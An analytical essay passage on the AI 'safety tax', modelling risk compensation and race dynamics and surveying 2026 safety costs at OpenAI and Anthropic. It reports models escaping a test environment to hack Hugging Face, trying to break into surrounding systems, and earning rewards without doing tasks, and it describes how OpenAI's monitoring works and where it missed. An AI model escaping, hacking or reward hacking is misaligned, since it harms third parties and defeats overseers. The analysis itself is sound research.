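If developers take every precaution whenever the tax is below a critical level, research that lowers the tax far enough removes the danger. But a developer may use a safety discovery for something else. Drivers sometimes respond to a safer car by driving it faster, and a developer that learns to control a given AI system better may decide to build a more powerful one. Economists call this risk compensation. (Unless a sentence credits them to a source, the formulas and numbers in this section, including all the tables, are original calculations.)

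The classic case is a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post about the effect, reports that the evidence is especially strong for NASCAR stock-car racing. Evidence from ordinary roads is harder to interpret because police data don't include the crashes that a safety feature prevented. The post suggests that training chatbots on human feedback may have had a similar effect in AI. The training made models more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

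### The safety-performance tradeoff model

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied the problem in a 2022 working paper on the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model. The paper does not seem to be public. Emery-Xu's CV links only to a web app that runs the model. The fullest explanation is in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager.

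The model starts from a curve that gives the best performance a developer can reach at each safety level. A safety discovery moves the curve outwards, so developers could build safer systems with the same performance. But the discovery also lets them build better-performing systems that used to be too dangerous, and competition pushes them to do so. According to Modeling Cooperation, this response can cancel the whole safety gain.

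A simple version shows how. Suppose a system's danger grows in proportion to its performance $p$, and reaches certain disaster at $p = m$:

$$s = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

A discovery that halves the danger of every system doubles $m$. Take two equal teams with an enmity of 1, let only the winner's system cause a disaster, and let each team's chance of winning be its share of total performance. Raising performance by 1% then raises a team's chance of winning by half a percent. At a disaster risk of $r = p/m$, it also lowers the team's safety level by $r/(1-r)$ percent. The teams stop where

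$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac13.$$

The discovery has dropped out. Whatever $m$ is, the teams push performance up until the risk is back at one third.

This stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which gains are prohibitively expensive. A team at the boundary can't turn a discovery into more performance, so the discovery makes its system safer. In the table, the boundary is a performance of 1. The last column replaces the share rule with the logit rule at a decisiveness of $k = 4$.

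| $m$ | Performance, share rule | Probability of disaster, share rule | Probability of disaster, logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 17% | 17% |

Under the share rule, the first tripling of $m$ does not reduce the risk, and the next doubling halves it. Modeling Cooperation shows the same pattern in a chart from the app, where total safety stays flat until the cost of alignment falls far enough for companies to reach the boundary.

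Safety research may therefore help most when developers don't care about safety, because such developers are already at the boundary. Raising $m$ from 2 to 3 would lower their risk from 50% to 33%, while the more careful teams in the table would stay at 33%. However, Modeling Cooperation adds in a note that a safety discovery might also help researchers push the boundary outwards. Developers at the boundary would then compensate somewhat, though probably less than those far from it.

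### Can the total risk rise?

Under the logit rule, raising $m$ from 1 to 1.5 raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%. Below the boundary, the teams' safety level is

$$s = \frac{2}{k\,e\,m},$$

so a better technique makes them less safe. The logit rule rewards each unit of performance equally, and the discovery lets a team gain more units for every precaution it drops.

Modeling Cooperation calls a rise in total risk an edge case that requires a safety improvement that scales to all levels of performance and a particular formula for deciding the winner. The group considers both assumptions "quite restrictive" and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The post doesn't name the formula, but if it is the logit rule, the second assumption is less unusual than it sounds, since several of the race models described earlier use that rule. The judgment that the result is unlikely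 would then depend mostly on whether real safety discoveries scale to all levels of performance.

### Why the subtraction model gives a different answer

In Armstrong and colleagues' subtraction model, a discovery that lowers the tax $t$ for every team never increases the danger, because it reduces what a team gains by dropping a precaution. Cutting $t$ from 1 to 0.8 raises performance by 0.2 at full safety, by 0.1 at half safety, and not at all for a team that takes no precautions. By contrast, in the example above, where performance is $m(1-s)$, raising $m$ helps a reckless team the most and a perfectly safe team not at all.

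A fixed budget can work like the subtraction model. Suppose a team spends a share $x$ of its budget on safety and the rest on capability, and reaches a safety level of $Ax$. A better technique raises $A$. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and the share rule, each team spends two thirds of its budget on safety whatever $A$ is, so the teams don't offset any of the improvement. If $A$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. A team can't respond by building something more powerful, because its performance depends only on what it spends on capability.

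The teams can still respond by spending less on safety if the technique changes the shape of the returns. In the earlier example, replacing $s = x$ with $s = \sqrt{x}$, so that a small amount of spending yields more safety, lowered the teams' safety share from 67% to 50% and the probability of disaster from 33% to 29%. The probability would have fallen to 18% if they had kept spending 67%, so their lower spending cancelled almost three quarters of the potential reduction. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out and reserves "risk compensation" for the choice of a more capable system. A lab that does no safety work of its own has no safety spending to cut, so only risk compensation can happen there.

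The effect of a discovery therefore depends on which systems it improves. A cheaper way to run a test that every system needs should lower the risk, but a method for controlling systems that developers previously thought too dangerous to build may not. Jensen and colleagues' parameter $\theta$ captures a related distinction because it sets how strongly an increase in performance reduces the safety a developer has paid for.

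### Compensation without a rival

A rival isn't necessary. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab that does no safety work itself and relies on an amount $R$ of research by others. The lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, which in this model is its performance $p$, and avoids a catastrophe with probability $\exp(-p/R)$. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, a world without AI is worth $b$, and each unit of performance adds 1. The lab therefore maximises

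$$(b+p)\,e^{-p/R}.$$

A small increase in performance raises the value of survival by a fraction $1/(b+p)$ for each unit and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction $1/R$. The lab sets the two equal, which gives

$$p = R - b, \qquad s = e^{\,b/R - 1},$$

as long as $R$ is larger than $b$. Otherwise it deploys nothing and the risk is zero.

If the lab considers a world without AI as bad as a catastrophe, $b$ is 0 and the risk stays at 63% however much research anyone does. If $b$ is positive, the more typical case according to the post, research makes a catastrophe more likely. With $b = 1$, the lab deploys nothing at $R = 1$, but takes a 39% risk at $R = 2$ and a 53% risk at $R = 4$.

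The post compares the lab to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If a better growing method makes carrots cheaper, she may buy more carrots and no more potatoes. In this comparison, carrots are capability and potatoes are safety. Safety research lets the lab have proportionally more capability at every level of risk, which is like making carrots cheaper. Subsidising that research may therefore lead the lab to choose more capability and no more safety.

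As in the SPT model, the result changes when there is a limit to useful capability. If capability above $p = 3$ adds no value, the risk peaks at 53% when $R = 4$, then falls to 31% at $R = 8$ and 10% at $R = 30$. The post gives aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight much less dangerous, because airlines gain very little by flying recklessly. In a motor race, a little more speed can decide who wins, so drivers have more reason to trade extra safety for speed.

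Taking more risk is rational for the lab. At $R = 4$ and $b = 1$, its expected payoff is 1.89, compared with 1 if it deployed nothing. Someone who would share the catastrophe but little of the benefit would judge the risk differently. The lab could also be wrong about the danger. If $b = 0$ and it believes there is twice as much safety research as there really is, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 37% to 14%. A commenter on the post concludes that when people overrate a safety measure, it is worth publicising how little it has achieved.

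Compensation can also favour safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers a reasonable developer that is short of time. It argues that progress in capability can let this developer do more for safety, because a developer that already has a very useful system loses less by giving up some usefulness. But it warns that some safety measures depend more on politics than on how much usefulness they sacrifice, and that the tradeoff model describes those cases poorly.

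### Small improvements and large ones

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology, or deploy a more capable one. Making the more capable version safer reduces the danger of each attempt to use it, but can also lead states to use it when they would otherwise have chosen a safer option.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most capable version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, the states use it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only when they are level. Above 20%, they never use it before mastering the technology. The overall danger is therefore lowest when the most capable version is either very safe or very dangerous.

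The next table applies the same values to two states that are already level. At each attempt, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of ending the race, by disaster or otherwise. The most capable version ends the race 95% of the time.

| Danger of each attempt with the most capable version | Overall danger, enmity 0.3 | Overall danger, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
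| 40% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 9% | 32% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At an enmity of 0.3, the turning point is 21%, so reducing the most capable version's risk from 30% to 20% makes both states switch to it and more than doubles the overall danger. Researchers would have to reduce this risk below about 8% to make the race safer than it was at the start. At an enmity of 0.6, the turning point is 34%. Both states already use the most capable version when its risk is 30%, so the same reduction lowers the overall danger from 32% to 21%.

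Safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones, because moderate rivals have more caution to lose. Enmity does not lower the danger in any row, so this is not an argument for it. Stafford and colleagues find that the pattern also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it.

These figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium, and the reversal depends on choosing that one. At an enmity of 0.3 and a danger of 30%, both states using the most capable version is also an equilibrium, with an overall danger of 32%. If mistrust has already led them there, the improvement to 20% helps. Whether a partial advance will backfire therefore depends on whether the rivals are actually holding back.

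Stafford and colleagues think a partial advance in safety may increase the danger from autonomous weapons. Major powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and such an advance could persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to field. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until these would reduce the danger substantially, or make a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it. The second suggestion works very well in the example, where enmity is 0.3 and the most capable version's danger is 20%. Reducing the weaker version's danger from 5% to 2% leads both states to switch to it, and the overall danger falls from 21% to 3%.

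### Who gets the discovery?

So far every team has benefited equally from a discovery. The subtraction model stops being reassuring when only one does. Return to A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, an enmity of 0.5 and full knowledge of each other's capabilities. If their tax sizes are $t_A$ and $t_B$, the leader can afford a safety level of

$$s_A = \frac{\Delta}{t_A - t_B(1-e)},$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead of 0.3. The table shows the effect of a method that cuts the tax from 1 to 0.8.

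| Who can use the method | A's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 40% |
| Both teams | 0.75 | 25% |
| Only the leader, A | 1.00 | 0% |
| Only the laggard, B | 0.50 | 50% |

Cheaper safety for B makes the race more dangerous, even though B loses. B could overtake A while keeping more of its precautions, so A has to give up some of its own to stay ahead. Cheaper safety for A makes the race safer. B is also better off when only A gets cheaper safety than when both do, because B's payoff is half of A's safety level.

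Modeling Cooperation likewise reports that helping only the leader with safety can reduce risk. Helping the laggard can also reduce risk when the leader is at the performance boundary, where taking more risk would no longer improve its performance. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, recommends sharing safety knowledge with the leader for another reason. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, the more capable teams are the most tempted to neglect safety.

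### Who pays for research that lowers the tax?

The safety tax falls only after someone discovers how to lower it. In a race between two equal teams, where neither team knows its own or the other's capability and $e = \mu = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of $1/(2t)$ at tax $t$ and has an expected payoff of half that, $1/(4t)$. If research lowered the tax from 1 to 0.8, each team's safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.625, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.3125.

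| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| A does the research and keeps it private | 0.313 | 0.250 | 44% |
| A does the research and publishes it | 0.313 | 0.313 | 38% |

The payoffs leave out the cost of the research. Publishing doesn't hurt A's odds, which stay even because B uses the cheaper method to add safety and leaves its performance unchanged. But A receives only half of the joint gain of 0.125. If the research costs 0.1, the two teams gain jointly, but neither would gain by paying for it alone. If it costs 0.05, either team would pay for it, but each would rather wait for the other's results. With five teams, each would receive only a fifth of the joint gain from published research.

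If results are kept private, neither team has a reason to wait for the other to do the research, because it would gain nothing from the other's results. At a research cost of 0.05, both teams would do the research, and the probability of disaster would fall to 38%. It would fall just as far if only one team did the research and published it, and the cost would then be incurred once instead of twice.

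The incentives are worse for research that scales with performance. In this section's first example, under the share rule, suppose A alone doubles its $m$ from 1 to 2. Its chance of winning rises to 60% and its payoff from 0.33 to 0.43, while B's payoff falls to 0.25. The probability of disaster barely changes, from 33% to 32%. If A published the discovery, both payoffs would return to 0.33. A developer therefore has a strong reason to pursue this research and keep it secret, even though it does little for safety.

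All these payoffs leave out people who aren't in the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in research that reduces them. Public funding can support some of this research, but a developer may then do less of it. Shared responsibility also complicates regulation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, and finds that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can backfire. One plausible reason is that the creator leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both can improve both safety and performance, because each then knows that the other will do its part.

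### Where on the curve does research help most?

The tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. In the forum post that distinguished "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones, Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax function" for the tax needed at each level of capability. Since no technology is perfectly safe, he suggests drawing several curves, one for each level of risk that people might accept. The curves lie close together when adding backups is enough to increase safety, and far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

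For AI, Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A developer may pay the tax easily for years and then struggle to pay it at a higher level of capability.

Where research helps depends on how much performance developers will give up for safety. Suppose a technology passes through stages at which safety takes away 5%, 15%, 36% and finally 10% of performance. In the earlier two-option race, where safety takes away a share of capability, two teams always choose safety when that share is below 20% and never when it is above 25%. Research that cuts the second stage's loss from 15% to 5% preserves performance, but both teams would have chosen safety anyway. Cutting the peak from 36% to 30% doesn't change their choices either, because 30% is still above 25%. Cutting the peak to 18% removes the danger because both teams then choose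 safety at every stage.

If teams can choose any level of safety, partial progress at the peak is useful. With $e = \mu = 1$ and two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, lowering an additive tax from 2 to 1 raises safety from 25% to 50%. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 has no effect, because the teams already take every precaution. In both versions, research is most valuable where the tax is higher than developers will accept. This is a problem because the research may have to be done before the systems at the peak exist.

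### Can safety research do harm?

Research that makes today's systems cheaper to control could bring developers to the peak sooner. The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that such research might also lead them to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. A household robot that sometimes injures people won't sell, and a company won't release a system it expects to kill its staff. Safety research weakens both of these restraints on deployment.

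Safety research can do harm when a developer accepts more risk than would be acceptable to everyone affected. Suppose a developer deploys a system if its risk of catastrophe is below 20%, while the public would want it below 1%. Research that reduces the risk from 30% to 15% leads the developer to deploy, which raises the danger from zero to 15%. If the developer would have deployed even at 30%, the same research halves the danger.

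In the post's worst case, alignment is very hard, decision-makers don't realise this, and safety is all or nothing. Research would then fix the small failures that might have served as warnings, but leave the fatal one. If alignment is achievable but not assured, extra research could determine whether it succeeds. Companies would also do some of the research themselves because they need their products to work, so outside researchers would have less effect, good or bad, than if they worked on problems that companies ignore.

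The author still favours continuing, arguing that a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter replies that the opposite is often true, because an activity can be very hard to stop once people are paid to do it.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, another forum post, is about who adopts the research. Reckless labs have financial reasons to reject even convincing findings, while cautious labs are more likely to accept them because of their leaders' values. If the cautious labs lose ground as a result, the reckless ones are more likely to build the most powerful systems. Suppose two labs perform equally well under the share rule, and the cautious one has a safety level of 0.9 and the reckless one 0.5. A new measure that raises the cautious lab's safety to 0.95 makes the race more dangerous if it reduces that lab's performance by more than 20%. This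 objection applies to research that produces additional precautions that reduce performance. A finding that let the cautious lab reach its old safety level with less loss of performance would improve its odds of winning.

Despite these results, the people who built the models do not oppose safety research. Modeling Cooperation calls it plausibly "extremely important" and concludes that technical work may not be enough without governance. A binding limit on performance would act like the performance boundary in the SPT model. If a regulator capped performance at 0.5, teams under the share rule with $m = 3$ in the first table would face a risk of 17% instead of 33%. Doubling $m$ again under that cap would halve the risk to 8%.

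## Which form do the costs of real safety work take?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic described what they had given up to make their systems safer. Their decisions include all the forms that modellers use: lost time, diverted budgets and reduced capability. (Unless a sentence credits them to a source, the calculations in this section are original.)

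### Lost time

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two-week pause is only a rough measure of that delay. Smaller training runs continued during the hold on the largest one, but many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

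Anthropic lost time before the July incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February it discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had started to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models train, for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks. Some of that month's work may also have improved capability, since a model probably learns little that is useful from a broken task.

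In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the earlier formula for a fixed test, a six-week delay lowers a team's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 47% if a breakthrough takes two years on average, and to 40% if it takes six months. If the first to finish always wins, a lab that is three months ahead still wins after the delay, but one that is a month ahead loses.

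Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). A 14-day wait takes up 8% of the time between models if a lab finishes one every six months, and 15% if it finishes one every three months. A 90-day wait would take up almost all of those three months. During the wait, the lab loses only the advantage of using the new model instead of the old one, but this loss recurs with every model and grows as development speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

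### Staff and compute

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a security effort that began in early April. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Later in the year, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models), and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

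OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies a great deal between jobs. The system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

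This is a proportional cost for each job, but the total depends on how many jobs need monitoring. OpenAI required monitoring for training and evaluations that involved tools, on models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. If monitored inference rises from a quarter of a lab's other computing to three quarters, the compute needed for monitoring rises from 5% of that other computing to 15%. The total tax can then grow faster than capability, as with the expensive safe agents discussed earlier.

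Other costs look more like fixed amounts. Once a lab has built a secure environment, it can run many jobs in it. But some of this work has to continue, and its cost can rise with the pace of development. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide on each one that the automated review flagged.

### Reduced capability

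OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore planned to open the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later. It also warned that automated checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

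The public product is therefore less capable than the system OpenAI built. A subtraction model could represent the restriction as a loss of performance, but only if the race is for customers, because OpenAI can still use the unrestricted system in its own research, subject to its internal controls.

### Which costs change who wins?

A race to build the most powerful system depends on what a lab can do internally, while a race for customers depends on what the lab sells. The table shows the direct effects of the 2026 decisions on each race.

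| Decision | Form | Effect on the research frontier | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause and hold on training | Time | Later training of new models | Later improvements |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Time | Next model starts at least six weeks later | Next model probably arrives later |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Time | Slower use of each new model in capability research | Little |
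| Anthropic's move of product engineers | Staff | Little | Fewer new features |
| Anthropic's move of training researchers | Staff | Fewer people on capability | Later improvements |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Compute | Less compute for research | Some interrupted tasks |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber functions | Capability | Little | Less capable for most users |

Delaying a release mainly affects the product, because a lab can keep using an unreleased model itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a similar pause on general releases in November. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September,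 according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN, and this kind of delay does affect research.

The difference can change a model's prediction. In the earlier two-option race with a 20% risk from unsafe development, two teams choose safety whenever it reduces their capability by less than 20%. Suppose safety reduces a lab's commercial performance by 30% but its research performance by only 10%. If the payoffs were the same in both races, the lab would keep its precautions in a race to the frontier but drop them in a race for customers.

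Over several years the two kinds of cost are harder to separate, because lost sales leave a company with less money for chips.

### The tax inside a model

Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derives the limits of this trade-off from the tax rate defined earlier. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, and each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Developers penalise large departures from the original model, so training can move the point only a limited distance $B$.

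Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the safety direction and the direction of a single capability, and $\Delta_C$ the change in that capability. The largest possible gain in safety is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

Young proves that some movement of the point always reaches this limit. If a developer refuses to change capability, the largest safety gain it can get is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the tax rate. With one capability, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. Such a developer can still get 99.5% of the safety gain it could get by ignoring capability when the tax rate is 1%, 95% when it is 10%, and 71% when it is 50%. A small overlap between safety and capability therefore reduces the achievable safety gain very little if training can improve safety without changing capability.

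The tax rate has a weakness as a measure of cost. Because it is a square, it is the same whether safety and capability point in similar or opposite directions. At an angle of 60 degrees, each unit of movement towards safety raises capability by half a unit. At 120 degrees, it lowers capability by half a unit. The rate is 25% in both cases. Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but by the formula safety and capability then rise together. Safety takes away capability only when the angle is more than 90 degrees. (This objection is original.)

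### What happens in larger models?

A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap. Larger models have more room to keep them apart. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation use the same skills, such as predicting how a reader will react, so a larger model would not separate them. If the unrelated features point in random directions, the tax rate is approximately

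$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m}{d},$$

where $\tau_0$ is the part that no increase in size removes, $m$ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident, and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

If $\tau_0$ is 2% and a model with 4,000 dimensions has 100 such capabilities, its tax rate is 4.5%. The table shows the rate after the number of dimensions quadruples.

| How the number of capabilities grows | Capabilities | Tax rate |
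|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 100 | 2.6% |
| It grows with the square root of the dimensions | 200 | 3.3% |
| It grows in proportion to the dimensions | 400 | 4.5% |

The theory therefore predicts a rate that shrinks towards a floor, unless accidental overlaps multiply as fast as dimensions. A modeller can't choose between a fixed and a proportional tax from this prediction alone, because the rate describes an angle, and the capability a developer loses also depends on how far it has to move the model. If a more powerful system needs twice as large a shift to be safe enough, the loss doubles even though the angle stays the same.

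Young proposes experiments to test the prediction but does not run them. The theory covers only small changes and average behaviour. Young expects a higher tax for making a model safe against people who try to break its safeguards.

### Measured losses

In the available measurements, safety training causes small losses of capability. Young, Niu and colleagues (2026) restricted safety training to changes that should not affect general capabilities, and performance fell by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67% in maths and coding. Mou and colleagues (2025) confined safety training to a small, separate set of changes and kept losses within about 1%. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training harmed reasoning more than other abilities.

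The low figures come from methods designed to preserve capability, so they are a poor guide to how much capability is lost in ordinary safety training. In the earlier model where safety takes away a share of a team's capability, if the whole tax were 2.67%, two equal teams would always choose safety when unsafe development carried more than a 2.67% risk of disaster. But benchmark scores don't measure performance in a race, and these methods may provide far less safety than a powerful system needs. The figures also leave out delays, staff and monitoring.

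### How developers choose safety measures

Race models usually assume that developers get as much safety as they can for what they give up. Redwood Research argues that this assumption is realistic for the reasonable but hurried developer discussed earlier. It can also be realistic for a developer that cares less about safety but will give up a limited amount for it, for example because valued employees threaten to leave. If those employees choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that reduce risk the most within that limit.

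Pressure from other groups can lead to worse choices. Regulators may require measures that are easy to verify, and outside assessors may concentrate on risks they can explain to their audience. Suppose a developer will give up at most 8% of its usefulness:

| Measure | Loss of usefulness | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better isolation of test systems | 2% | 4 points |
| Monitoring | 4% | 6 points |
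| A public pause | 6% | 3 points |

A developer free to choose the safest option picks isolation and monitoring, which reduce risk by 10 points at a cost of 6%. If critics insist on a pause, the developer has room to add only isolation, and the two measures reduce risk by 7 points at a cost of 8%. Redwood Research therefore warns against treating safety as a general budget that people should simply try to increase. People may do better to demand particular measures, chosen partly for political feasibility.

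The 2026 decisions fit both accounts. Anthropic began its security effort and froze its training environments in April, before any public scandal, because its own staff had seen problems. OpenAI paused after a public incident, but it also had new evidence of danger from that incident. Even a developer that tries to spend efficiently can misjudge where the danger is. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. Anthropic likewise concluded that it had neglected evaluations in its security work, especially those run by outside partners.

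Competition also limits how much a developer will do alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause dangerous training. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, thezvi interprets Anthropic as willing to slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. But the prospectus also disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, according to Tech Trenches, so Anthropic was willing to accept some delay alone. A race model would predict the gap between Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone, since no lab loses its place under a common rule.

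Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay, because only Anthropic knows the original schedule and decides when to resume. The blog still accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even so, a delay that rivals cannot verify gives them little reason to slow down.

### What did the costs buy?

No public data series measures the whole safety tax for any frontier developer. Companies report their safety work in weeks, staff numbers and percentages of compute, which nobody can add up without knowing how much each contributes to performance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's work on AI risks only as a "substantial fraction" of its efforts.

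Even a complete total of these costs would not give the tax size $t$, because that also depends on how much safety the lab gained. Suppose two labs each pause for six weeks. One raises its safety level from 0.80 to 0.95, and the other from 0.94 to 0.95. The second lab's delay per unit of safety gained is 15 times as long. The cost of a pause after an incident may also include repairs that the lab could have made more cheaply before the incident.

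OpenAI has published some evidence of improvement. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But these are different models, and OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the comparison does not show what the pause achieved. A test of this kind also cannot give the probability that a system causes no disaster.

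Investors' reactions do not show how large the cost is either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Most published cases are also measures that companies agreed to pay for. Without data on the measures they rejected as too expensive, nobody can estimate the highest tax they would accept.
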